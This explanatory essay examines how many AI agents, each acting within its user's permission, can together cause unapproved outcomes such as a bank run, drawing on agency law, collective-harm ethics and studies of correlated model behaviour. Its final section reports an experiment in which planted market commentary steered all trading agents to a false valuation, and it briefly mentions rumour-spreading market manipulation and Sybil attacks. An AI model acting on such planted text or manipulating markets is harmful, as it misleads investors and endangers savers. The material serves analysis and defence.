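# How authorized actions by many AI agents add up to outcomes nobody approved

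## The problem, shown in one case

AI agents are software systems that pursue goals for people in digital environments, for example by searching, negotiating, buying, selling or moving money. Most work on their safety examines whether a single agent does what its user wanted. But when many people use agents at the same time, the agents' actions can add up to an outcome that none of those people asked for, such as a bank run or a share price crash, even if every agent follows its instructions.

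In this invented case, one million people each keep $10,000 at the same bank, for a total of $10 billion. They all use the same AI assistant and have told it to keep their money wherever it is safe and earns the most. The bank has lent out or invested most of the deposits, as banks do, and holds $2 billion in cash. A rumour then spreads that the bank has made large losses. The assistant picks up the rumour, compares the bank with its competitors and, within an hour, moves $3 billion out of 300,000 accounts. The other savers have no second account ready to receive a transfer. The bank's cash runs out after the first 200,000 transfers, and it has to find another $1 billion by borrowing or by selling assets in a hurry.

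A mistake is hard to find in any single account. If a bank may be in trouble and another one pays as much interest, moving the money is a sensible reading of "safe". One transfer takes 0.0005% of the bank's cash. If a fifth of the savers or fewer had left, the bank could have paid them all, so the harm done by each transfer depends on how many others happen in the same hour. Each agent stayed within its instructions. Nobody asked for a run, and most savers would have objected to one, especially the 700,000 whose money is still in the bank. The example leaves out deposit insurance, which in many countries would cover a balance of this size and weaken the reason to move it.

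Each saver in this case is a *principal*, the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts. An *assistant* is an AI agent that takes actions for a user, such as buying, selling or moving money. The *provider* is the company that runs the model or assistant that many users share. The *venue* is the place where the actions meet, such as an exchange, a shop platform, a road network or, in this case, the bank. *Authorization* is a principal's permission for an action, with its stated and implied limits. The savers stated that the money must be safe, and presumably implied other limits, such as not paying a large fee to chase a slightly better rate. An *aggregate outcome* is a result of many actions together that no single one of them would produce. The run on the bank was an aggregate outcome that nobody authorized, although the savers had authorized each transfer.

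One company can fill more than one of these roles. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), an economics paper on markets with AI agents, distinguishes "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from one platform to another, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. With a bowling-shoe agent, the venue is also the provider. If the bank had supplied the savers' assistant, it could have anticipated the transfers, but it would also have had an interest in keeping the savers from leaving.

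### One system or a million?

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) classifies the ways people delegate tasks to AI by how many people delegate and how many AI systems do the work, always listing the number of people first.

| Kind of delegation | Who delegates to what | An example from saving |
|---|---|---|
| Single/single | One person to one AI system | One saver uses one assistant |
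| Single/multi | One person to several AI systems | A wealthy saver runs separate agents for cash, shares and bonds |
| Multi/single | Several people to one AI system | The members of a savings club share one assistant that manages the pooled money |
| Multi/multi | Several people to several AI systems | Many savers use many assistants, all of which deal with the same banks |

An institution can count as a single person in this scheme if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one. A company may qualify, but a million savers who have never met do not.

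Critch and Krueger wrote about the risk of human extinction, a far larger matter than a bank run, but their point about the number of people and AI systems involved applies here too. Most technical research on AI safety up to 2020 dealt with one person and one system, and they doubted that this arrangement would last. The makers of a powerful system have an economic reason to copy it and sell the copies, and other research groups have reasons to reproduce what it can do. Critch and Krueger leave open whether it would then be enough to make each system serve its own user well. On an optimistic view, people would sort out the rest by ordinary means, as governments did when they agreed in 1987 to ban chemicals that damage the ozone layer. On a pessimistic view, people would struggle to do so without technical preparation, as the stock market "flash crash" of May 2010 suggests, in which competing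 firms' trading algorithms played a part. They argue only that it is wise to prepare. The savings case gives some support to the pessimistic view, because the bank is $1 billion short even though nothing went wrong between any of the million savers and their assistants.

Where the savings case belongs in the table depends on whether a million copies of one model count as one system or a million. Critch and Krueger think both views may be useful. Their rough test for "multiple" systems is *operational separation*, which means that the units run on physically or virtually separate hardware, with a lot of information flowing inside each unit and relatively little between units. By that test the savers have many assistants, because each copy handles one saver's balance and instructions and exchanges nothing with the copies working for other savers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*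 (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, also treats each running instance of an agent, with its own context, as a distinct entity.

But the copies also share a model, and that determined the outcome. The same instruction and the same rumour lead them to much the same choice, and if the provider changes the model, every copy changes. For the bank, the morning went about as badly as if one customer had withdrawn $3 billion. Checking whether the transfers had permission means considering a million assistants separately, because each had its own principal and its own instruction, but it is safer to treat them as one when estimating how much money could leave in an hour.

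Critch and Krueger also caution against treating a group of separate units as a single agent, because this hides the difficult work of balancing each unit's independence against the functioning of the whole. They had in mind a group of systems that all serve one person. Balancing is harder among a million savers, because no single person can decide how much of each saver's interest to give up for the rest.

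### From permitted acts to a result nobody approved

An outcome of this kind can arise in several ways. In *correlation*, many assistants do the same thing at the same moment because they run on the same few models or respond to the same news. In *feedback*, each action changes the conditions that the other assistants respond to and gives them a reason to repeat it. This mechanism is behind regulators' warnings about AI and bank runs. In *tacit collusion*, sellers' pricing agents hold prices above the competitive level without any agreement to do so. In *congestion*, assistants make a request so easy to send that everybody sends it, which overloads a shared resource. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applications, of which many firms now receive several times as many as before. In *redistribution*, an assistant benefits its own user at somebody else's expense.

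A single event can involve more than one of these. Correlation started the run on the invented bank. The bank's cash was a shared resource, and too many simultaneous withdrawals used it up. It went to the first 200,000 savers, at the expense of the 100,000 behind them whose assistants had made the same decision a few minutes later. If news of the queue had then led the assistant to move still more accounts, feedback would also have contributed.

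None of this requires the copies to communicate. In *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, an article about a US brokerage app, Roberts (2026) asked what would happen if trading agents began to "confer with one another" and moved together into or out of an asset, but the agents could move together without conferring.

### Three problems that look similar

In the savings case, an inspector could check all 300,000 transfers against the savers' instructions and find no violation. If the assistant had instead put a saver's money into a cryptocurrency, or borrowed against the account to earn a higher return, it would have exceeded its permission. The fault would lie within one account, where an inspector could find it by comparing the action with the instruction, and the provider could fix it with a tighter limit.

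Or suppose that a user had bet against the bank's shares and ordered an assistant to spread the rumour. That user wants the run, and this is market manipulation. The natural remedies are for the assistant to refuse and for the authorities to pursue the user. The two problems can occur together, since a manipulator might start a rumour because assistants respond to it predictably. Even then, each saver would have authorized only a transfer, and catching the manipulator would not protect the bank from the next rumour, which might start by accident.

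The case is different again when one owner's agents act in concert. An investment fund might hold 300,000 accounts, run an agent in each and empty them all in the same hour. This is single/multi delegation, and one principal can approve the total, forbid it or answer for it. But the venue may be unable to tell this case from the savers' case. Reid and colleagues discuss the *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many independent agents. In the bank's records, a fund that does this could look just like 300,000 strangers who happen to use the same assistant.

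### How far assistants already act for people

An assistant can give advice or execute transactions. Shahidi and colleagues make a similar distinction between agents that help the user make a better decision and agents that perform a task entirely on the user's behalf. If the assistant had only recommended a transfer, 300,000 people would have had to notice the message, believe it and act on it. Some would have been at work, and others would have ignored it. Advice can also start a bank run, but probably a slower and smaller one.

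Consumers are much more willing to take shopping advice from AI than to let it buy for them. *48% of Online Shoppers Now Use AI Before Buying* (PYMNTS, 2026) shows how common the advice has become. In a survey of 2,026 US adults, 68% used an AI agent at least once a week for a personal task, but 50% were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*). That share ranged from 34% among Millennials to 65% among Boomers. The survey came from SEON, which sells fraud prevention and so has some interest in finding such worry, but European research points the same way. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, November 2026) reports that most European consumers are comfortable with advice but not yet ready to give an agent control of their money. *Report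 claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026) puts the share of consumers who trust agents to complete transactions without their approval at one in ten. Apart from the 48% and 68% figures, these findings measure attitudes, which are an imperfect guide to behavior.

AI agents can already make payments. Reid and colleagues note that Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders of two large banks authorize an AI agent to complete purchases. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period. Companies have been more cautious with their own agents. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted mostly used agents for internal work whose results staff or software could check, or limited customer-facing agents to narrow tasks such as processing documents. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports a global survey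 of the sector in which over half of firms were experimenting with agents and around 21% were beyond the pilot stage.

The most concrete figures on execution come from investing. In May 2026 Robinhood, the brokerage in Roberts's article, began letting customers connect their own AI agents to its trading platform. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents to trade in, according to the company's announcement of its own in-app agents (Robinhood, 2026). Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's roughly 29 million customers would have access to the in-app agents within the week, but the announcement said only that they were "coming soon" to eligible US customers. The 150,000 early users are about 0.5% of Robinhood's customers, and far fewer than the million savers in the invented case.

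Robinhood says agents use its tools almost 30 million times a day. Roberts described this as agents "transacting" on the platform, but the tools include sources of market data. Across 150,000 accounts, the figure comes to about 200 uses per account per day, which sounds more like software checking prices than making 200 trades.

Robinhood's agents can reach only the money in a dedicated account, and the customer has to approve each trade unless they switch that setting off. While the setting is on, the agent's role is closer to giving advice than to trading on its own. A planned feature called Loops goes further towards execution by turning a strategy into a standing instruction that the agent repeats around the clock. Other firms, including eToro, Public and Coinbase, also let customers connect agents. In the demonstration Roberts saw, Robinhood customers could choose among two OpenAI models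 and one from Anthropic, and the company was offering one of the OpenAI models free until the end of the year. If many customers choose the free model and turn off approval, many separately owned accounts will be trading on the same model.

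## What a user's permission covers, and why permissions do not add up

In the savings case, the provider could defend the run on the bank with a short argument:

1. Each saver permitted the transfer from their own account.
2. The run consisted only of those transfers.
3. If people have permitted every act that makes up an outcome, they have permitted the outcome.

It would follow that the savers authorized the run. Most of them would have objected to it, so at least one of the premises is probably wrong.

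### How far one permission reaches

The law of agency has long addressed what a person has permitted a human agent to do. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, compare its answers with the way computer scientists specify tasks for software. An agent's *actual authority* covers what the principal said and what the agent "reasonably understands" to be necessary for the task. Lawyers call the second part *implied authority*. In one of their examples, a principal asks an agent to send a document by overnight mail, spend at most $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The principal has not named a carrier, so the agent may reasonably choose one that charges $95 over a $75 carrier that has been unreliable lately. An agent that spends $150 has probably exceeded its authority and would have to pay the extra $50 itself.

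By this standard, each saver permitted the transfer, because it was a sensible reading of "safe". Probably few savers also implied "but do not take part in a run", since a saver who fears for the bank wants to leave before the others do. The answer might change for an agent that knew 299,999 similar transfers were about to happen, because what an agent can reasonably understand depends on what it knows. But no copy of the assistant knew this.

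Other people's actions can also push a purchase outside the user's permission. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs, and note that it isn't obvious what an agent told to buy groceries during a bird flu outbreak should do when prices jump. If a million assistants bought eggs on the same morning, the early purchases might be within their users' implied limits and the later ones, at higher prices, outside them.

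The second premise needs correcting, because the run also depended on the timing of the transfers and on the bank's decision to keep only part of its deposits in cash. The same 300,000 transfers would probably have caused the bank little trouble if they had been spread over a year. The provider can add the bank's decision to the list of permitted acts, since banks may lawfully do this, but it cannot add the timing, which is not an act and which no saver had a say in.

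The argument fails because "they" changes meaning halfway through the third premise, from each saver to all savers together. Each saver permitted only one transfer, so nobody permitted 300,000. Each permission also rested on an assumption about other people. A saver who writes "keep my money safe" expects an assistant to watch the bank and react to its condition, and assumes that the reaction won't affect that condition. This is true of one transfer but not of 300,000 in an hour.

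Some of the people affected gave no permission at all. If the bank cancels a bakery's credit line to save cash, the baker never agreed to that, and no saver could have agreed on the baker's behalf. A saver can only authorize an assistant to move that saver's own $10,000. The power to empty a bank within an hour comes from the assistants acting together. Reid and colleagues include this among the failures they examine, noting that populations of agents may acquire collective capabilities that no single agent has and that no principal sanctioned.

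### Nobody approves a market price either

A better defence of the bank run is that, although nobody approved it, nobody had to. Nobody approved this morning's price of bread, the layout of the old part of a city, or the meaning of the word "okay" either, since each came out of many separate choices. If such results needed the consent of everyone they affect, a single objector could stop a million people from moving their savings. Unplanned results are also often useful. When bread becomes scarce, a higher price leads some people to buy less and some bakers to bake more, although no one has worked out how much bread the city needs. Savers also have a right to withdraw their own money, and no saver has a right to make the others keep theirs in the bank.

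The American philosopher Robert Nozick defended a principle much like the third premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his best-known example, a million people each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Nobody chose the new distribution of wealth, but Nozick thought it was just if people had been entitled to the money they spent. He also noted that people who didn't buy a ticket still have everything they had before.

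That addition does not work in the savings case, because the 700,000 savers whose money was not moved now have a claim on a bank that is $1 billion short of cash. Still, the defence is right about most unplanned results. Nobody approves the price of bread either, so an objection to a bank run needs a further reason beyond the fact that nobody approved it.

### Four tests for an unplanned outcome

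The four questions below are a proposal for drawing that line. They do not come from a statute or from the philosophers discussed later in this section. One "yes" is a reason for concern, and several are a stronger reason. The questions are only for assessing the outcome, so the answers do not establish who, if anyone, did wrong.

- Would users withdraw their permission if they knew what the assistants would do together?
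- Does the result defeat the aims for which users gave their permission?
- Does it harm outsiders in a way that some rule exists to prevent?
- Does it bypass a body that is entitled to make the decision?

In the savings case, whether savers would withdraw permission depends on when they are asked. During a run, a saver who learns that 299,999 others are leaving has a reason to leave faster. It makes more sense to ask when savers give their instructions, before anyone knows who will be at the front of the queue. The 700,000 savers without a second account would then have good reason to object to an assistant that empties their bank on a rumour. The 300,000 with a second account would have a two-in-three chance of immediate payment, and some of them might accept those odds. So a large majority would probably withdraw permission. A provider could ask a sample of its users instead of guessing.

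The run also defeated the savers' aim. They wanted their money to be safe, and the transfers made the bank less safe than the rumour alone would have, although the first 200,000 savers did get their money out. Many countries require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a wave of withdrawals, partly to protect outsiders, including borrowers such as the baker and the rest of the banking system. This rule binds only the bank, so no saver breaks it, but the run causes the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. The answer to the last question is a weaker "yes". Supervisors usually have the power to decide whether to rescue, sell or close a failing bank, but a run that takes an hour leaves them very little time to use it. They can still act afterwards, with fewer options.

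For an ordinary price rise, by comparison, all four answers are "no", even though nobody approved the new price. For example, a heatwave is coming, 100,000 people tell their assistants to buy a fan for at most $60, and the price rises from $40 to $50. Most of the buyers would still have wanted the fan if they had known the price would rise, and anyone unwilling to pay $50 could have set a lower limit. They will also get what they wanted, which is to be cool. Other shoppers pay $10 more, but the sellers receive that $10, and no general rule protects shoppers from other people's demand for fans. Public bodies don't normally set the price of fans either.

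Different facts would change the answers. If the sellers had agreed among themselves to charge $50, the outsiders would still lose $10, but it would be the kind of loss that competition law exists to prevent.

### Can a harmless act be wrong?

Even if the run was a bad outcome by these tests, it does not follow that any one of the 300,000 transfers was wrong, because the bank would have been in much the same trouble without it. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, calls this the *problem of collective harm*. Each person can argue that their own act makes no difference, so they have no reason to avoid it. If the argument works, morality gives no one a reason to act differently in many cases where people together do serious damage.

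The best-known examples come from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the "bad old days", each of a thousand torturers has his own victim and turns the switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference any single turn makes, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on each of the thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the *harmless torturers* and holds that each acts just as wrongly as in the bad old days.

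Parfit gives two possible explanations. One is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so each torturer adds a tiny amount to the suffering of each of a thousand people, which is a large amount in total. The other is that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act itself harms no one. Parfit was inclined to accept the first explanation, but he preferred to rely on the second because fewer people would dispute it.

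Under his principle, members of the group act wrongly if they know the facts and believe that enough others will act the same way. This applies to the torturers but not to the savers, who didn't know the facts or expect others to act the same way, and who had a decent reason to want their money moved. The principle might apply to a provider that knew how its assistant would respond across a million accounts.

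Nefsky doubts that the appeal to a group works as it stands. A torturer could reply that his act makes no difference to the pain, so it isn't part of the set of acts that causes it, and Parfit would need to explain why it is. One answer, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, is that people belong to a group when they intend to do their part in a shared project, such as building a sandcastle. But both Nefsky and Kutz point out that many harms involve no shared project. Drivers do not set out to warm the planet together, and the savers did not set out to drain a bank, so Kutz's answer would not cover them.

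### The sums behind a small chance of a large harm

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) rejects the claim that single acts make no difference when many people's acts together cause harm. As a consequentialist, he judges acts by their results. He argues that in all such cases most acts change nothing, but occasionally one triggers a large harm. He says people who cannot tell whether their act will be the trigger should multiply the harm by the probability that it will be.

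The arithmetic is easy to see at the bank. Suppose that after its cash has gone, the bank pays savers by selling loans in blocks of $10 million, one block for every 1,000 transfers. Each hurried sale loses $50,000. Moving the money is worth $20 to the saver. A saver who does not know how many others are leaving has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a sale, so the expected loss to others is

1/1,000 × $50,000 = $50.

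The expected loss of $50 is more than the $20 gain, so Kagan's consequentialist would condemn the transfer. The size of the blocks does not change the expected loss. With blocks ten times as large, the chance of triggering the loss would fall to 1 in 10,000 and the loss would rise to $500,000, so the expected loss would still be $50. In general, if every *T*th act triggers a harm of *T* × *h*, the expected harm of one act is (1/*T*) × (*T* × *h*) = *h*, which is also the average harm per act.

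In Kagan's own example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have been sold. If customers buy 67 chickens in a day, no single purchase makes a difference, because 66 sales would have led to the same two crates. If they buy exactly 50, every purchase makes a difference, because 49 sales would have led to only one crate. For someone who knows nothing about the day's total, the chance that it is a multiple of 25 is still 1 in 25. For someone who knows there will be exactly 66 other purchases, the expected harm of buying a chicken is zero, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist would then have no objection to buying it.

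This exception has an odd consequence for a provider, which may be able to count the transfers. If it knew that 100,400 would follow once the cash had gone, it could truthfully say of each one that stopping it would not prevent a single sale, even though the transfers would cost the bank $5 million. Knowing the total should make a provider more careful, but if it judges the transfers one at a time, it can use that knowledge to excuse every one of them.

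Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, disputes the assumption that the chance of triggering the harm is 1 in *T*. He imagines a man called Richard who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. A buyer who knows all this also knows that sales will almost certainly not end up exactly at that threshold. The chance that one purchase makes Richard print another 5,000 shirts is far below 1 in 5,000, so the expected effect is close to zero rather than one extra shirt. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains have similar buffers, such as unsold meat that goes to dog food. The likely distance to the threshold matters most. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post about Nefsky's work, she has similar doubts about expected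 value and draws on Budolfson's buffers.

Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move the thresholds further apart without removing them. A rarer trigger can set off a larger harm, and consumers who know only that buffers exist have little idea where the thresholds are. He adds that a small fall in this year's profits from cattle may affect how much ranchers invest in later years. But he accepts that reasoning alone cannot settle the matter, because the expected harm depends on the evidence a person has, and someone who knows that the threshold is far away can ignore it.

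A bank's cash is a buffer in Budolfson's sense. On a normal day, a saver has good reason to think that one more withdrawal is harmless. Shared assistants weaken Kagan's argument further, because they can make the total number of withdrawals jump. Suppose that 3,000 savers withdraw on 99 days out of 100, and that on the remaining day a rumour leads the assistant to move 300,000 accounts. The bank has enough cash for 200,000 withdrawals. The total is never close to 200,000, so no single saver's withdrawal determines whether the cash runs out. For a harm that arrives all at once, such as the closure of the bank, each transfer therefore has an expected harm of about zero, even though the bank runs short on one day in a hundred. The expected harm is much larger for the decision about how the assistant responds to rumours, because that one decision moves the total from 3,000 to 300,000.

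Nefsky looks for a solution that does not depend on such sums. In her doctoral dissertation, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, she rejects the assumption that an act can help to bring about an outcome only if it makes a difference to that outcome. She returns to the point in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023), using Parfit's example of ten thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man an extra drop, which he will not notice. Nefsky argues that any good reason to add the pint must explain how doing so could help the men. If the only point were to express solidarity, holding up a banner would do just as well.

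In the same paper, Nefsky considers a proposal that people have a reason to avoid an act if it would make them part of a group that does harm, even a merely possible one. She objects that, on this view, nobody should walk down a quiet street, because people would be crushed if the whole city did so at once. Her objection sets a useful limit on blame for taking part, which is that the risk has to be real. For a saver acting alone, a simultaneous exit by 300,000 others is about as remote as the crowd in the quiet street. It becomes a real possibility when they all use the same assistant, but a saver may have no way of knowing that they do.

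### Why blame thins out

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a related difficulty, the *problem of many hands*, in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, and in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson rejected the simple solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everybody in the organization equally. He preferred to ask what each official contributed and knew, and he was wary of the excuse that somebody else would have done the same.

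Splitting the blame equally would make each of the 300,000 savers responsible for about $3,333 of the $1 billion shortfall. Parfit argued against such shares. Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. If a fifth joins them, an equal split credits each person with saving twenty lives. But the four could have saved all the miners without the fifth, who could have saved ten other people elsewhere. A share of the total is a poor guide to what a person should have done, and it would be a strange way to judge a saver who was asleep when the assistant moved the money.

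Asking Thompson's questions of each party in the savings case reveals very little blame. Each saver gave one instruction and knew nothing about the others. The bank held a normal amount of cash. The assistant carried out the transfers, but Riedl and Desai note that agency law uses financial and even criminal penalties to keep human agents in line, and these don't work on software. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that interactions between agents can cause failures that fall outside any single organization's controls.

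The provider is easier to single out than most of Thompson's officials, because one company's model made all 300,000 decisions. Whether the provider is also legally liable is a separate question. Singling out one provider would be harder if five companies had each supplied 60,000 of the savers with an assistant. Each company could point out that its own customers withdrew only $600 million, which the bank could easily have paid. Each could add that the bank would have run out of cash even without its customers' withdrawals, since the other four companies' customers withdrew $2.4 billion.

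## Correlation: when a million agents behave like two or three

If five companies had supplied the savers' assistants, the bank would have been safer only if some of the five assistants had reacted differently to the rumour. That depends on their *correlation*, the degree to which their actions vary together from one occasion to the next. A correlation of 1 between two assistants means that they always move in step, and a correlation of 0 means that knowing what one does doesn't help predict what the other will do.

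Economists use "herding" more narrowly than most people, who often apply it to any mass movement in a market. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, define it as disregarding one's own information to follow what others do. In *coordination*, each party adjusts to others' actual or likely actions, as when drivers all keep to the same side of the road. Correlation doesn't require following or adjusting to others. The copies of the savers' assistant reacted alike to the rumour, much as people open their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

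### Why a bigger crowd does not average out

A bank with a million accounts can normally rely on deposits and withdrawals to mostly cancel out, because one saver gets paid while another withdraws money for a holiday. How well they cancel depends on how correlated the movements in different accounts are.

Suppose *N* agents each take an action, such as moving some amount of money. Each action has variance σ², a measure of how widely it varies around its mean, and *r* is the average correlation between two agents' actions.

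1. The variance of the total is the sum of the agents' own variances, plus a covariance for every ordered pair of agents. There are *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of *r*σ² on average, which gives *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)*r*σ².
2. The average action is the total divided by *N*, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by *N*². This gives σ²/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*r*σ².
3. Rearranging the terms gives

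Variance of the average = (1 − *r*)σ²/*N* + *r*σ².

The term with *N* shrinks as the number of agents grows, and for a million agents it is close to zero. The other term, *r*σ², stays the same however many agents join. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calls it a risk floor.

The *effective number of decision-makers* expresses the same result as a head count. It is the number of independent agents whose average action would vary as much as that of the correlated ones. The average of *n* independent agents has a variance of σ²/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for *n* gives

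*n* = *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

For a very large crowd, this is roughly 1/*r*.

| Average correlation | 10 agents | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice between any two agents, makes a million agents equivalent to a hundred independent ones.

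In the earlier bank example, 3,000 savers withdraw on 99 days out of 100 and 300,000 on the remaining day, for an average of 5,970 withdrawals a day. If a million savers decided independently at that rate, the daily number would almost always fall within a few hundred of the average. With the shared assistant, the standard deviation is nearly 30,000. The share of savers who withdraw varies as much as it would among about seven independent savers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. The correlation is this low because it combines many quiet days, when the savers have little in common, with one day when the assistant moves them together. A low average correlation is therefore weak reassurance to a bank, because a single day of mass withdrawals could exhaust its cash.

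### How alike the models are

*Model monoculture* means that many users' agents run on the same few models. Its effect depends on how similarly copies of one model act, and on how similarly different models act. Ross and colleagues studied the similarity between different models by giving seven of them 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between a share's price and its true value, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged five answers per model for each scenario and subtracted the part of each model's trading that the price gap explained, because buying an underpriced share pushes its price towards the true value. Then they compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

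The leftover trading had a variance of 0.021 for a single model. Averaging an unlimited number of such models would only reduce the variance to 0.010, so the floor is nearly half the single-model variance. More capable models were also more alike. A regression on the pair's average capability and on whether the two models came from the same company explained 48% to 58% of the differences between pairs, depending on the measure of capability. Only capability had a detectable effect. Higher correlation does not necessarily raise the floor, because the floor also depends on σ², and Ross and colleagues note that better reasoning may reduce σ².

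The study covers only seven models, and each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. Most of the models were small, cheap versions. Averaging five answers removes some of the randomness in a single agent's decision, which probably makes the correlation look higher than it would be between two individual agents. Subtracting the response to the price gap has the opposite effect, because it excludes trades that all the models would make together for a good reason.

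Measurements outside finance cover far more models and also find strong similarity. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both answered wrongly picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, versus 33% by random choice. More accurate models again made more similar mistakes. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, by about 2 percentage points on those questions and 7 on another set answered by more models. An effect this small would be easy to miss with 21 pairs. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate unfamiliar quantities and found that the errors of two models correlated at about 0.65, using measures that limit the influence of extreme answers. Models of the same family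 were not clearly more alike than others.

Taking a vote among several models therefore adds less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The corresponding figure for human judges was between 4.0 and 5.8, depending on the dataset. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

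All of these tests have a correct answer, and models that learn from similar text may well share misconceptions about it. Models can differ more on choices that depend on taste. In the shopping experiments of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), three models from different companies gave the same products very different market shares. This helps a seller only if shoppers are spread across the models, because copies of one model would still favour the same products.

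*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly copies of one model behave when they bet on the answers to questions in a simulated market. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from 5 copies to 40 barely changed that number. Across four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

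Begin and colleagues trace part of the similarity to preference training, in which developers train a model towards the answers that raters prefer. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. The result is uncomfortable because developers use the same kind of training to make assistants helpful and safe. However, the models were small and the questions were about common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations.

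### Kohli's count of two investors

Saurabh Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, uses the formula to estimate how many independent investors a large population of AI-advised clients is worth. The calculation needs three inputs:

- **Provider concentration, 0.66.** This is the probability that two randomly chosen users have the same provider. One company had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, and squaring and adding up all the providers' shares gives 0.66.
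- **The share common to all models, 0.48.** This is how much of the variation in one model's views also appears in the others.
- **The personal share, 0.4.** This is how much of the variation in an agent's views comes from its client's own circumstances. The model accounts for the other 0.6.

Two clients of the same provider share all of the model's part. Two clients of different providers share 0.48 of it. On average, a pair of clients therefore shares

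0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.48 = 0.82

of the model's part. Since the model accounts for 0.6 of the variation, the correlation between two clients' agents is 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.49. The effective number is 1/0.49, or about 2.0, whether the agents serve a million clients or a hundred million.

Spreading the clients over more providers has a limited effect. Among companies that pay for access to models, the concentration is about 0.28, which raises the effective number to 2.7. Even if no two clients had the same provider, they would still share 0.48 of the model's part, so the correlation would be 0.6 × 0.48 = 0.29 and the effective number about 3.5.

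The arithmetic is sound, but some inputs are better supported than others. The provider shares measure how often people use chatbots, which may differ from how much money the chatbots advise on. The 0.48 comes from the seven models that Ross and colleagues tested. The 0.4 isn't based on a measurement, and the result is very sensitive to it. Elsewhere in the paper, Saurabh Kohli tries values between 0.2 and 0.9, which would give effective numbers between 1.5 and 12 if the other two inputs stayed the same.

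The correlations from the betting experiment allow a rough check without any assumption about the personal share. If two clients' agents correlate at 0.68 when they use the same model and at 0.40 when they use different ones, a concentration of 0.66 gives an average correlation of 0.58 and an effective number of 1.7. If no clients shared a provider, the effective number would be 2.5. But the copies in that experiment had no clients, so their answers differed only by chance. Differences in real clients' circumstances would probably raise the effective number.

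An effective number of two describes the agents' views, so it doesn't imply that all the money leaves the market together. In Saurabh Kohli's simulated market, shared views mostly moved money from one share to another.

### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Correlated agents can be useful if they are right. Ross and colleagues tested this in a simulated market for one share, in which language models traded alongside "noise traders" that bought and sold at random. The share's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The price followed the true value more closely as models replaced more of the random traders. When only models remained, the price was off by 1.3 to 2.1 on average, depending on the model. All the agents saw much the same evidence that the share was too cheap or too expensive, and they corrected the price together.

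The researchers then added eight pieces of market commentary to what every agent read in every round. Each one claimed that the official estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, an agent that followed the commentary would value the share at well under 100 and sell when it should have bought. In markets containing only models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of a market with only random traders. One model traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. With neutral commentary, every trade had been in the right direction.

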